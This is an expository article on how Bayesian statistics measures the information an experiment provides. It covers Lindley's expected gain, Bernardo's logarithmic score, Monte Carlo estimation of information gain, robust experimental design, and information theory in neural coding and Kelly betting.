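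DeGroot measured the information in a single outcome using Raiffa and Schlaifer's comparison of the new best decision with the old one. In the estimation task, this gives the squared change in the mean. In the reporting task, it gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, not the fall in entropy. This is an argument for using the divergence to measure the information in a single outcome.

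An experiment that ranks higher in Blackwell's order has at least as much information by each of these measures, and QuantEcon credits DeGroot's 1962 paper with the result that the two conditions are equivalent. Feldman's *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments* studies a weaker ranking based on a single measure of uncertainty, in which one experiment ranks at least as high as another if it leaves no more expected uncertainty, whatever the prior. Lindley's comparison over all priors is the case in which the measure is entropy.

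These rankings compare averages, so a better experiment can often produce the less informative result. In DeGroot's example, an instrument gives a reading anywhere between 0 and 3 if one theory is true, and anywhere between 1 and 4 if the other is. Readings from 1 to 3 are equally probable under both theories, so the scientist learns nothing two-thirds of the time. A colleague who is told only whether the reading is above 2 always learns something. But if the theories start out equally probable, the expected information gain is 0.333 bits from the exact reading and only 0.082 bits from the colleague's record.

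### When information and value disagree

The last row of the table reverses the order of the two tests. Both posteriors of the 80% test, 0.973 and 0.692, are above one half, so a person who has to guess will say "true" whatever the result, and will be right 90% of the time with or without the test. The alarm test gives a third as much information, and 99 times in 100 it only raises the probability from 0.900 to 0.909. But one time in 100 the alarm goes off, and the person then knows that the hypothesis is false and changes the guess, which raises the overall chance of guessing correctly to 0.91.

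Much larger amounts of information can be useless for guessing whether a hypothesis is true. For example, a test might never give a false positive and miss one true case in nine. A positive result proves the hypothesis, and a negative one lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.5, so "true" is at least as good a guess as "false" after either result. The test therefore doesn't help someone who only has to guess, even though its expected gain is 0.269 bits, more than half of the 0.469 bits there are to learn.

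The amount of information therefore limits its value but does not determine it. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) proves that value is concave in amount if the experiment is always the best one of its size for the decision at hand, so the first bit is worth at least as much as the next. It also proves that even a very small amount from such an experiment is worth something in any non-trivial decision. If the experiment is the worst of its size, the first small amount is almost always worth nothing. In the guessing problem, the best small experiments add about 0.0032 to the chance of being right for each hundredth of a bit. Learning the truth outright adds 0.0021 per hundredth of a bit, and the worst experiments add nothing until they reach 0.269 bits.

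Frankel and Kamenica's *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (2019) explains where the disagreement comes from when a hypothesis is either true or false. Many decisions depend only on whether the hypothesis's probability is above some threshold, such as 0.5 for guessing or 0.8 for the bet with $100 to gain and $400 to lose. An outcome has value for such a decision only if it moves the person's belief across the threshold, and its value grows with how far past the threshold the belief moves. The 80% test is therefore useful only for thresholds between 0.692 and 0.973.

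They also show that every decision about such a hypothesis is equivalent to a weighted collection of threshold decisions. For entropy, the weight on a threshold r is 1/[r(1 − r)], which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99. Lindley's measure therefore suits someone who faces many kinds of decision, especially those that require near certainty. The weights add up to infinity, so they cannot be the probabilities of facing each decision. Someone who will face one threshold decision, and thinks all thresholds equally likely, should measure uncertainty by the variance.

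### Bernardo's reply: reporting as a decision

A scientist often has no particular decision in view. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), José Bernardo, a student of Lindley's, noted that decision theory requires scientists to maximise expected utility, but they seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. He proposed treating the publication of results as the decision. The scientist reports a probability distribution q for θ and receives a reward that depends on q and the true value of θ.

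Bernardo placed two main conditions on the reward. It must be proper, meaning that scientists maximize their expected reward by reporting exactly what they believe. A reward equal to the probability that the report gave to the truth is not proper. Someone who gives one of two hypotheses a probability of 0.9 expects a reward of 0.82 from reporting honestly and 0.90 from claiming certainty. The reward must also be local, meaning that it depends on the probability that the report gave to the true value, not on how the report spread the rest over the false ones.

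Together with smoothness, these conditions leave only the logarithm. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short version of the argument, which goes back to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Let f(q) be the reward when the report gave the true answer the probability q. Suppose that a scientist with beliefs p₁, p₂ and p₃ reports them honestly, and then considers moving a tiny amount of probability ε from the second answer to the first. The expected reward changes by

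ε [p₁ f′(p₁) − p₂ f′(p₂)]

If honest reporting is optimal, this change must be zero, since otherwise moving probability in one direction or the other would do better than honest reporting. It must be zero for all beliefs, so x f′(x) must equal the same number A for every x, and therefore f(x) = A log x + B. McCutcheon shows that the result holds even without assuming that f is smooth.

With this reward and A = 1, the expected reward of an honest report is minus the entropy of the scientist's beliefs, plus the constant B. An experiment therefore raises the expected reward by the average fall in entropy, which is Lindley's expected gain. B does not affect the choice of experiment, even if it varies with θ, because the posteriors average to the prior. Bernardo concluded that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility.

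### Is locality reasonable?

Few people object to properness, which rewards honesty, so the argument depends mostly on locality. *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, an online essay with the same title as Bernardo's paper, calls the result "remarkable" but says locality is harder to motivate than properness.

McCutcheon defends locality with an example. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die of unknown bias. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. For "tails, then a six" and "tails, then another number", Amy's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, and Beatrice's are both 0.15. The coin lands heads. A local score treats them equally, but the popular quadratic score, which adds up the squared errors over all the answers, penalizes Amy 0.140 and Beatrice 0.135. Their forecasts differ only about a die that nobody rolled, so it is hard to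 explain to Amy why she did worse.

The philosopher Jim Joyce once defended a principle that favours Beatrice. He argued that if two reports are equally inaccurate, the report halfway between them should be more accurate than either. Beatrice's report is halfway between Amy's and the mirror image of Amy's. Joyce reasoned that a random change of belief, as likely to move a person away from the truth as towards it, should count as harmful. McCutcheon replies that shifting probability among false answers doesn't move anyone towards or away from the truth.

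The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the logarithm because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to something that then happens. If the event occurs, it also penalizes a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ by 17 bits more than a forecast of 10⁻⁵, although there is seldom a good reason for choosing one over the other. McCutcheon finds an infinite penalty fair for someone who was certain and wrong, and points out that the penalty for giving an event a one-in-a-trillion chance is only about 40 bits. The sensitivity to small probabilities also matters little on average, since a forecaster who says 10⁻¹⁰ when the true chance is 10⁻⁵ loses about 0.00015 bits per forecast.

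*Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020) points out that if reports did not have to obey the laws of probability, a person could get a perfect local score every time by giving every answer a probability of 1. The local score therefore can't justify having probabilistic beliefs. The quadratic score does not have this problem, because for every incoherent report there is a coherent one that is certain to score better. Bernardo's argument is unaffected because it allows only probability distributions as reports.

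Locality is least convincing when some wrong answers are better than others. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams. Two reports give that dose a probability of 0.4, but one puts the remaining 0.6 on 11 milligrams and the other puts it on 100. They earn the same logarithmic reward, though any doctor would prefer the first. Lindley's measure also ignores the distances between possible values of θ, which is why it does not depend on the scale used for θ. Ginebra observes that this independence loses its appeal when a parameter has a definite physical meaning.

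Locality also does not single out the logarithm when there are only two possible answers, because the probability given to the true answer fixes the other, which makes every score local. The test that reveals the truth 28% of the time narrowly beats the 80% test by entropy at a prior of 0.5, but the 80% test wins clearly by variance, and so by the quadratic score, at 0.090 to 0.070. Bernardo's conditions cannot settle which ranking is right for a single hypothesis unless we also require the same kind of score as for questions with more answers.

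Bernardo also used Lindley's measure to choose priors. Scientific reports and public decisions often have to rest only on what follows from documented data, and Bernardo (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics*, treats this case as important in its own right. The reference prior, which is meant for such cases, is roughly the prior under which the data are expected to add the most information, in the limit of many repetitions of the experiment. For one continuous parameter in a regular problem, it is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. If θ is the chance that a coin lands heads, for example, the reference prior is proportional to 1/√[θ(1 − θ)]. Ginebra stresses that such a prior depends on the experiment. Two researchers who study the same θ by different methods may therefore start from different priors.

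### Adding up over successive experiments

Lindley's expected gains add up over successive experiments. DeGroot proved that every measure of the kind he had defined has the same property. The proof for entropy carries over, because the expected value of V after the first experiment is added in the first gain and subtracted in the second, so it cancels in the sum, whatever V is. Some statisticians thought that this property set Shannon's measure apart, and *Changes in Utility as Information* cites Lindley's 1956 paper for the claim.

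For example, one run of the 80% test is worth nothing by the best-guess measure. But two runs have a 0.1 probability of both being negative, which would lower the probability of the hypothesis to 0.36, and the person should then change the guess. Two runs therefore raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.900 to 0.928, with the first run adding 0 and the second 0.028. These gains sum to the total, but the second is larger than the first, whereas by Lindley's measure each repetition adds less than the one before.

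Shannon's third requirement, which helps to single out entropy, is about splitting the unknown into stages, not about successive experiments on the same unknown. The best-guess measure fails it. Among events with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the best guess is wrong half the time. Shannon's two-stage version starts with a fair coin toss, followed half the time by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The best guess is wrong half the time in the first stage and one time in three in the second, so the total is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3 instead of 1/2.

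### Which measures are valid?

Ginebra set three requirements for any measure of the information in an experiment. The measure must give each experiment a single real number. It must give zero to an experiment whose outcome has the same probabilities for every θ. And if Blackwell's order places one experiment above another, the measure must not rank it lower. Fisher information fails the first requirement when it depends on the unknown θ, but its average over a fixed distribution qualifies, as do Lindley's measure and the value of sample information for any decision.

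The requirements exclude some plausible measures. One proposal scored an experiment by how little noise its outcomes contain, using the average entropy of the outcome for a known θ. This score can differ between the full data and a sufficient summary of them, even though both lead to the same posterior.

Ginebra deliberately left out further conditions. One is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, the information should be the average of the information from each. Adding this condition leaves exactly the measures that average some convex function of the posterior. This class is still wider than DeGroot's, because the function may depend on the prior. It includes the average size of the change in belief. For the 80% test, the probability of the hypothesis moves by 0.073 after a positive result and by 0.208 after a negative one, or 0.108 on average.

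Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of the information in a piece of news valid if it equals the value of that news in some decision problem that does not depend on what the person believes. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: news that changes no beliefs contains no information, no news contains a negative amount, and the expected total from two pieces of news does not depend on their order. The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the squared change in belief are valid, but the fall in entropy is not, because it can be negative.

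The size of the change in belief fails the condition on order. If a person with a prior of 0.9 learns the truth straight away, the probability moves by 0.180 on average, and a later run of the 80% test adds nothing. If the test comes first and the truth second, the two movements add up to 0.258 on average. Every measure that behaves like a distance fails in the same way. For a fixed prior of 0.9, the average movement is twice the value of the experiment in a decision with its threshold at 0.9. This is why the average movement can meet Ginebra's requirements. But once the person's belief has moved to 0.973, the threshold would have to move there too, and the threshold of a single decision problem does not change with the person's beliefs.

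Each valid measure of information also corresponds to exactly one valid measure of uncertainty. On a graph of uncertainty against belief, the information in an outcome is the vertical gap, at the posterior, between the curve and its tangent at the prior. For entropy the gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and for variance it is the squared change in the mean. Anyone who measures uncertainty by entropy but information by the squared change in the mean will generally find that the expected information from an experiment differs from the expected fall in uncertainty.

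The choice of measure matters when someone sells information. Frankel and Kamenica consider a seller who will eventually reveal everything but can delay part of it, and whose payment depends on how each piece of news changes the buyer's beliefs. If the payment is proportional to the size of the change, a seller who knows the truth about the hypothesis can earn 43% more on average by first releasing a result as reliable as the 80% test and revealing the truth later. They prove that a payment rule never rewards delay if and only if it is a valid measure of information. Under such a rule, the seller expects to earn the same whether or not they delay.

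## Choosing experiments by expected information, 1959 to 2026

In 1959 the statistician Mervyn Stone applied Lindley's measure to linear regression, which fits a straight line or a similar formula to noisy measurements. Researchers who use regression can often choose the experimental conditions, such as the dose each animal receives. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected information gain from such an experiment has an exact formula. For most other models a computer has to estimate the gain, and for decades this was too slow for much practical use.

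### Regression and D-optimality

Suppose a researcher can measure at any setting z between −1 and 1. Each reading equals θ₁ + θ₂z plus a normal error with variance 1, so θ₁ is the height of the line at z = 0 and θ₂ is its slope. The two parameters have independent normal priors, each with variance 1.

Precision is the reciprocal of variance, and for two unknowns it becomes a 2 × 2 matrix. The prior precision matrix here has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A measurement at z adds a matrix with rows (1, z) and (z, z²). After measurements at z₁ and z₂, the posterior precision matrix has the determinant

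3(1 + z₁² + z₂²) − (z₁ + z₂)²

The region in which the height and slope probably lie shrinks as the determinant grows. The expected gain in nats is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the posterior determinant to the prior determinant. The prior determinant is 1 in this example.

| Settings | Determinant with the prior | Expected gain (nats) | Determinant without the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
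| −1 and 1 | 9 | 1.10 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 3 | 0.55 | 0 |

The best design puts one measurement at each end. Statisticians call maximising this determinant Bayesian D-optimality (D for determinant). Ordinary D-optimality leaves out the prior and maximises the last column. It scores two measurements at the same setting as zero, because many lines fit them equally well. With a prior, two measurements at the same end are worth 0.80 nats, because they still narrow down the line's height there.

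Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that a prior affects the algebra in the same way as measurements from an earlier experiment. For example, if the researcher has already taken two readings at the right-hand end, the next two should both be at the left-hand end. This gives a determinant of 25, compared with 21 if the researcher takes one at each end.

The readings do not appear in the determinant, so in this model a researcher loses nothing by planning every measurement before seeing any results.

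### Design as a decision

In 1972 Lindley, following Raiffa and Schlaifer, treated the choice of an experiment as a decision. The best experiment has the highest expected utility, assuming that the researcher will make the best final decision after each outcome. The utility can depend on the experiment itself, so it can include the cost. Bernardo showed that maximising expected information is the special case in which the final decision is a report of the researcher's beliefs.

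Chaloner and Verdinelli organised their review around this scheme. They stress that two experiments with the same statistical model can need different designs. One trial might compare several similar treatments with a control, and another might give increasing doses of a single drug. A method without priors would usually give both trials the same design, but the best way to divide the patients differs because the researcher knows different things beforehand.

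In 1995, Chaloner and Verdinelli knew of only one true case study in which researchers had formally used Bayesian ideas to design a scientific experiment before running it. One of their examples came from a laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which had run 54 similar experiments to find the dose of a drug that kills half the mice. The laboratory usually tested six equally spaced doses on ten mice per dose, a design it chose for convenience. It could have used the earlier results to form a prior for the later experiments.

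### Choosing the next observation

In machine learning, Lindley's rule can select training data. Noise in the outcome does not count towards the expected gain, so the rule favours cases on which plausible models confidently disagree. Suppose two equally probable models estimate the chance that a scan shows a tumour. Both give 50% for the first scan, but for the second, one gives 90% and the other 10%. The diagnosis is equally uncertain for both scans, but the first diagnosis would provide no information about which model is right, while the second would provide 0.531 bits.

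MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, derived three such criteria, which differ in what the learner wants information about. The most common choice today is the model's parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that this can waste effort on unusual inputs that reveal a lot about the parameters but matter little for the predictions people want. Its alternative, which measures the expected information about those predictions, led to better predictions across a range of datasets and models.

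Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, calculated the long-run gain from using earlier results to choose each setting, rather than drawing every setting at random from a fixed distribution. Under either method, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials. With a single unknown, how fast the variance shrinks under random settings depends on their average Fisher information, while maximising expected information achieves the rate of the best setting. The researcher can't identify that setting at the start, but the choices move towards it as the posterior narrows.

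Paninski applied this to psychophysics, where a researcher estimates a volunteer's detection threshold by asking whether they detected each stimulus. Suppose the chance of detection follows a logistic curve and rises from 12% to 88% over a tenth of the range of intensities. Stimuli spread at random over the whole range then require about ten times as many trials as well-chosen ones to reach the same precision. The advantage of choosing stimuli well grows as the threshold gets sharper. If the threshold is perfectly sharp, each well-chosen trial yields a full bit, as in a game of twenty questions.

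The theorem assumes that the true model is among the candidates, that the prior does not exclude it, and that for every false candidate at least one setting would show that it is false.

### Estimating the expected gain

To use the rule, a researcher has to calculate the expected gain for every experiment under consideration. In terms of the outcome, it is

I(θ; x) = E[log p(x | θ) − log p(x)]

where E denotes the average over values of θ from the prior and the outcomes they produce. A computer can simulate such pairs and usually has a formula for p(x | θ). The difficulty is p(x), which is itself an average of p(x | θ) over all values of θ. *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) explains why a logarithm makes this awkward: without it, the two averages would merge into one. If there are only a few possible outcomes, the computer can go through them one by one. Otherwise the traditional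 method is nested Monte Carlo, which has four steps:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior and simulate an outcome x from it.
2. Draw M new values of θ from the prior and average the probabilities they give to x. This average is an estimate of p(x).
3. Subtract its logarithm from log p(x | θ).
4. Repeat the first three steps N times and average the results.

The answer is too high on average. Errors in the estimate of p(x) lower its logarithm on average, because the logarithm falls more steeply below any point than it rises above it. Step 3 subtracts that logarithm, so the errors raise the answer. For the 80% test at a prior of 0.9, the true gain is 0.105 bits, but the method gives an average of 0.216 bits with M = 1, 0.117 with M = 10 and 0.106 with M = 100. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows that increasing N alone cannot remove such a bias, so M has to grow too.

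This means that accurate estimates take a lot of computation. According to *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), M should grow like the square root of N, and the typical error then shrinks with the cube root of the total work, rather than with the square root as in ordinary simulation. Making the estimate ten times as accurate therefore takes 1,000 times the work instead of 100 times.

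*Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (2020) removes the bias altogether. The exact gain equals a rough estimate plus an infinite series of corrections, each from doubling M. The method computes one term of this sum, picked at random, and divides it by the probability of picking it, so the result is right on average. This takes a finite amount of computation on average, and the error again shrinks with the square root of the computation.

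Another remedy is to learn an approximation once and reuse it for every simulated outcome. In *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019), Foster and colleagues did this in several ways. One of them trains a neural network q(θ | x) to approximate the posterior and uses the inequality

I(θ; x) ≥ E[log q(θ | x) − log p(θ)]

The two sides differ by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x)), so the bound is exact if the network's q(θ | x) equals the true posterior. In the example, approximating the posteriors of 0.973 and 0.692 by 0.95 and 0.75 gives a bound of 0.095 bits, not far below the true gain. Approximating p(x) instead gives an upper bound, so a researcher who computes both knows the true value lies between them.

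Lower bounds also help find the best design. *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (2019) describes how a computer can adjust the design and the network together to raise the bound. Maximising an upper bound this way would reward bad approximations.

Nested Monte Carlo also gives a lower bound if the computer includes the value of θ that produced x among the values it averages in step 2. This "contrastive" bound can't exceed ln(M + 1) nats, because the average can't be less than 1/(M + 1) of the probability that the true θ gives x. Estimating a gain of 10 nats with values drawn from the prior therefore requires an M of more than 22,000.

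Some recent work avoids nested simulation. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds that are exact for linear models with normal errors and loosen as the model becomes less linear.

### Planning a whole sequence

In a series of experiments, the usual procedure is to run the one with the largest expected gain, update the beliefs and repeat. This can miss experiments that are only useful together. For example, the encrypted yes-or-no answer and the coin toss that encrypted it give 1 bit together, but neither gives any information alone. Suppose a scientist has time for two experiments and can also run the 80% test. At a prior of 0.5, one run of the test has an expected gain of 0.278 bits, so a scientist following the usual procedure would run it first. They would then run it again, for a total expected gain of 0.461 bits,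 whereas planning both experiments together would give the full bit.

Planning ahead means finding a design policy, a rule that selects the next experiment based on all the results so far. Deep Adaptive Design, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to act as this rule. During training, the computer draws a value of θ, simulates the whole series of experiments with the network choosing each one, and scores the complete record with a contrastive bound. It then adjusts the network to raise the score. Information gains add up over successive experiments, so a choice whose benefit comes only later still raises the score.

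*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, notes that this score can be computed without working out a new posterior after every step, because the values of θ used for comparison come from the original prior. The researcher doesn't have to work out new posteriors during the real experiment either, since the network goes directly from the results to the next choice. Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks choose almost instantly and have gained more information in tests than the step-by-step procedure.

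The computation moves to the training stage, where it can be heavy. In *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026), which covers systems described by differential equations, each simulated series requires solving the equations once to produce the data and again for every comparison value. A trained network can also perform poorly in conditions that its training did not cover. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) found that a leading network often made poor choices under strict constraints, and added some planning during the experiment. The system in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) lets the researcher supply extra knowledge during the experiment, and learns a filter that determines how much to rely on it.

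Active inference, the theory of behaviour derived from the free energy principle, also scores sequences of actions partly by their expected information gain.

### When the model is wrong

Better computation does not help if the model is wrong. MacKay wrote that all three of his criteria assume a correct set of hypotheses, which "may prove to be their main weakness". A Bayesian calculation accounts for uncertainty about θ, but not for the possibility that no value of θ is right.

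Rainforth and colleagues give linear regression as an extreme example, because the expected gain is always highest for measurements at the ends of the range. Suppose that the true relation in the earlier example is the curve z², and the researcher takes 50 readings at −1 and 50 at 1. The average reading is about 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is nearly flat. Its estimated height at the midpoint is about 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.10, but the true height is 0. The formula still gives a gain of 4.6 nats for the experiment. A few readings at the midpoint would probably expose the mistake, but a researcher following the rule would never take one, because its expected gain is only half that of another reading at an end.

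### Remedies of 2025 and 2026

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change how beliefs respond to data and how the researcher values an experiment. They replace the likelihood with exp(−ωℓ), where ℓ is a loss that measures how badly a value of θ fits the outcome. The learning rate ω sets how strongly the data count. Some choices of ℓ give little weight to extreme readings. The researcher values an experiment by its Gibbs expected information gain, which is the average divergence of the resulting posterior from the prior. This average also gives less weight to outcomes that look contaminated. The Gibbs expected information gain reduces to Lindley's measure if ω is 1 and ℓ is the negative log-likelihood.

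They tested the method on four problems under three conditions: a correct model, outliers in the data, and the wrong distribution of errors. One problem was to choose five times at which to measure the concentration of a drug in patients. When half of the readings could be outliers, the new method predicted the data better than the standard one. With a correct model it did worse, because it learned more slowly. Another problem was to locate two hidden sources from 30 signal readings. The new method again did better with outliers, but not with the wrong error distribution, which differed only slightly from the assumed one.

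Choosing experiments by the new measure generally worked better than choosing them by Lindley's measure and changing only the analysis. But the researcher has to pick ω and ℓ before seeing any data, and a poor combination can be harmful. In the drug problem, one version of the method got worse as it collected more data. In a linear regression problem, most of the methods protected against bad readings but still measured at the ends of the range, which would not show whether the relationship was curved.

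*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats design as a game. The researcher chooses how to select experiments, and an imaginary opponent then picks the true probabilities to minimize the information gain. These probabilities must stay within a fixed average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the researcher's model, because otherwise the opponent could make the outcome independent of θ and leave nothing to learn.

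The solution is to maximise Sibson's mutual information, which depends on a number α between 0 and 1. An α close to 1 means the researcher trusts the model, and the quantity is then close to Lindley's measure. At α = 0, no experiment has any value. The researcher should also raise the likelihood to the power α when updating beliefs. With α = 0.5, a positive result from the 80% test raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.947 instead of 0.973, and a negative result lowers it to 0.818 instead of 0.692.

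In their regression test, the real errors had heavier tails than the model assumed. Choosing the setting by Lindley's measure instead of at random reduced the typical error of the estimates from 0.682 to 0.257, and the robust method reduced it only slightly further, to 0.247. Robustness mattered more in a test that divided 100 people between two versions of a product to estimate each version's success rate. The results varied more than the model assumed, and the typical error was 0.109 with a random division, 0.106 with Lindley's measure, 0.071 with the robust method at α = 0.147 and 0.076 with the Gibbs measure at the same α. The robust design put all 100 people in one group, which reduced the average error over the two rates but would give a researcher who wanted to compare the versions no new information about the other one.

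Abdulsamad and colleagues also found that a straightforward search over noisy estimates tends to settle on poor designs. Instead, they draw designs at random, favouring those with high estimates but staying close to an initial distribution. In a regression problem with ten unknowns and 256 outer simulations, their designs fell short of the best possible value by 0.018 on average, compared with 0.282 for the straightforward search.

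*Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Shen and Huan, 2026) addresses a different risk, that a design with a high expected gain will happen to produce an uninformative result. The method maximises U − λV, where U is the expected gain, V is the variance of the gain over possible outcomes, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that variance. U and V come from the researcher's own model, so the penalty gives no direct protection if the model is wrong. The maximin measure contains a similar penalty when α is close to 1, but its variance also includes differences between values of θ after the same outcome.

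In one of their test problems, the unknown θ lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher chooses a setting in the same range. A setting of 1 has a slightly higher expected gain than a setting of 0.2. But at 1, the reading is almost ten times as sensitive to changes in θ when θ is large as when it is small, so the gain depends heavily on the true value of θ. At 0.2, the sensitivity is nearly constant. With λ = 0.2, the criterion already ranks the safer setting higher.

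They also looked for the best place in a square area to put a sensor to help locate a source of pollution. The corners have the highest expected gain, but a sensor there can give a nearly useless reading if the source is badly placed. As λ increases, the best location moves to the middle of an edge and then into the interior, which greatly reduces the variance and modestly reduces the expected gain. Each simulation of the pollution's spread took 1.2 seconds, so evaluating a single location with 10,000 runs would have taken 3.3 hours. Shen and Huan trained a neural network to imitate the simulation about 100,000 times faster.

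## Information in theories of living systems, 1954 to 2010

Psychologists and biologists began using Shannon's theory at about the same time as Lindley, but at first for a different problem. An animal's senses produce far more signals than its brain can process separately, so the earliest theories were about how nerves should encode them. Later theories dealt with how much a signal is worth to an organism, or where an animal should go to find the next one. All these theories use much the same mathematics, but few involve choosing between observations.

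### Efficient coding

Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, used a guessing game to measure how predictable a picture is. He divided a simple picture of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells, each white, black or brown, and had six people guess the colours one cell at a time. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but they each made between 13 and 26. From these errors he estimated that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits, out of a possible 6,340.

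The errors came mostly at edges, especially where an edge changed direction. Attneave also marked the 38 points where the outline of a sleeping cat curved most sharply and joined them with straight lines, and the result was still recognisable as a cat. In *Information along contours and object boundaries* (2005), Feldman and Singh derived an exact formula for the information at each point of a contour. The formula confirms Attneave's claim about curvature and implies that the parts of an object's outline that bend inwards carry more information than those that bend outwards.

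Attneave thought that a major function of perception was to describe a scene economically. The physiologist Horace Barlow applied the same idea to nerve cells in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961). He proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to use fewer impulses while losing little information, giving the most common messages the outputs with the fewest impulses.

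Suppose that two nerve fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two others leave it. In 80% of short intervals neither A nor B fires, in 10% only A fires, in 9% both fire, and in 1% only B fires. If the relay copies its input, it sends an average of 0.29 impulses per interval. If it instead fires both outgoing fibres only in the rarest case, B alone, and fires a different one of them for each of the two middle cases, the average is 0.21. No information is lost, because each input still has its own output. One of the outgoing fibres now fires exactly when only one of A and B fires, so an observer recording from it could not explain its activity by looking at either input alone.

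In Lindley's terms, the unknown is the message entering the relay, the outcome is the message leaving it, and the choice is the code. Barlow assumed noiseless nerves, so every reversible code transmits all of the input's entropy, and Lindley's measure is the same for all of them. These codes differ in how many impulses they use.

Forty years later, Barlow (2001) withdrew part of the hypothesis in *Redundancy reduction revisited*. He still thought that animals needed to discover the regularities in their sensory messages, but no longer thought that the brain used them mainly for compression. The two human optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has about a billion neurons, so the cortex does not seem short of channels. Compressed codes also make learning harder, because an animal often needs to count how frequently something happens, and this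 is difficult if the neurons that respond to it also respond to many other things. Barlow concluded that the best code depends on what the brain will use the information for.

### Infomax

Real nerve cells are noisy, so codes also differ in how much information they transmit. Linsker's 1988 paper *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* applied his "infomax" principle to signals passing from one layer of cells to another. The principle selects, from a set of allowed connections, those that maximise the mutual information between the receiving layer's input and output.

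Linsker's simplest model has normally distributed signals and noise. The input is a mixture of wave-like patterns. If pattern k has variance λₖ, the cells amplify its variance by a factor zₖ, and the noise has variance B, then the mutual information in nats is

R = ½ Σ ln(1 + λₖzₖ/B)

Each term has the same form as Lindley's expected gain from measurements with normal errors, with the amplification in place of the number of measurements. The cells divide a fixed total amplification among the patterns. If two patterns have variances of 1 and 0.2, the noise has variance 1 and the total is 10, the best division gives 7 to the first pattern and 3 to the second. The best division was the same for ten measurements of two groups with those prior variances.

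When neighbouring inputs were correlated and long connections were noisier than short ones, Linsker's calculation produced cells that added the signals from the centre of a small region and subtracted those from around the centre, as many cells in the retina do. A cell that received a single signal over time learned to subtract the signal's earlier values from its recent ones, which made the cell sensitive to change.

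Infomax and Lindley's rule both fix the probabilities of the unknown and choose the channel, but they differ in what is unknown. For Linsker it is the signal that has already reached the cells, and he stressed that the environment, or an earlier stage of processing, sets its probabilities. Processing data cannot add information about the world, so a better code can only keep more of what the senses have already picked up, while moving the eyes can bring in new information.

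A code can also preserve the wrong information. Suppose a laboratory report gives the result of the 80% test and the outcome of a coin toss unrelated to the hypothesis. The channel can carry only one binary digit per report. The toss has an entropy of 1 bit and the result 0.827 bits, so under infomax the channel would transmit the toss. The receiver would learn nothing about the hypothesis, whereas the result would have provided 0.105 bits of information about it.

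### Kelly's gambler

In the same year as Lindley, John Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories also applied mutual information to a problem that did not involve designing a code. Some engineers had already built radar detectors to maximise mutual information. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered this unjustified without further analysis, because Shannon's theorem gives the quantity a meaning only when messages can be encoded. Kelly found another meaning by imagining a gambler who receives noisy reports of results over a private wire while he can still bet on them.

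Suppose the gambler bets on one new hypothesis after another, each with a prior probability of 0.9, and the wire carries the result of the 80% test. The odds are fair, so a dollar on "true" returns $1.11 if the hypothesis is true, and a dollar on "false" returns $10 if it is false. Kelly proved that wealth grows fastest in the long run if the gambler divides all of it between the two answers in proportion to their posterior probabilities. That means betting 97.3% on "true" and 2.7% on "false" after a positive result, and 69.2% on "true" and 30.8% on "false" after a negative one.

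| Test result | Hypothesis | Probability | Wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | True | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Positive | False | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Negative | True | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Negative | False | 0.08 | 3.08 |

The average logarithm of the last column is 0.105 bits, which is the mutual information between the test and the hypothesis. In the long run, wealth therefore grows by a factor of 2^0.105 per bet, or about 7.5%. After 100 bets, it has typically multiplied by around 1,400. Without the wire, the best possible growth rate at fair odds is zero.

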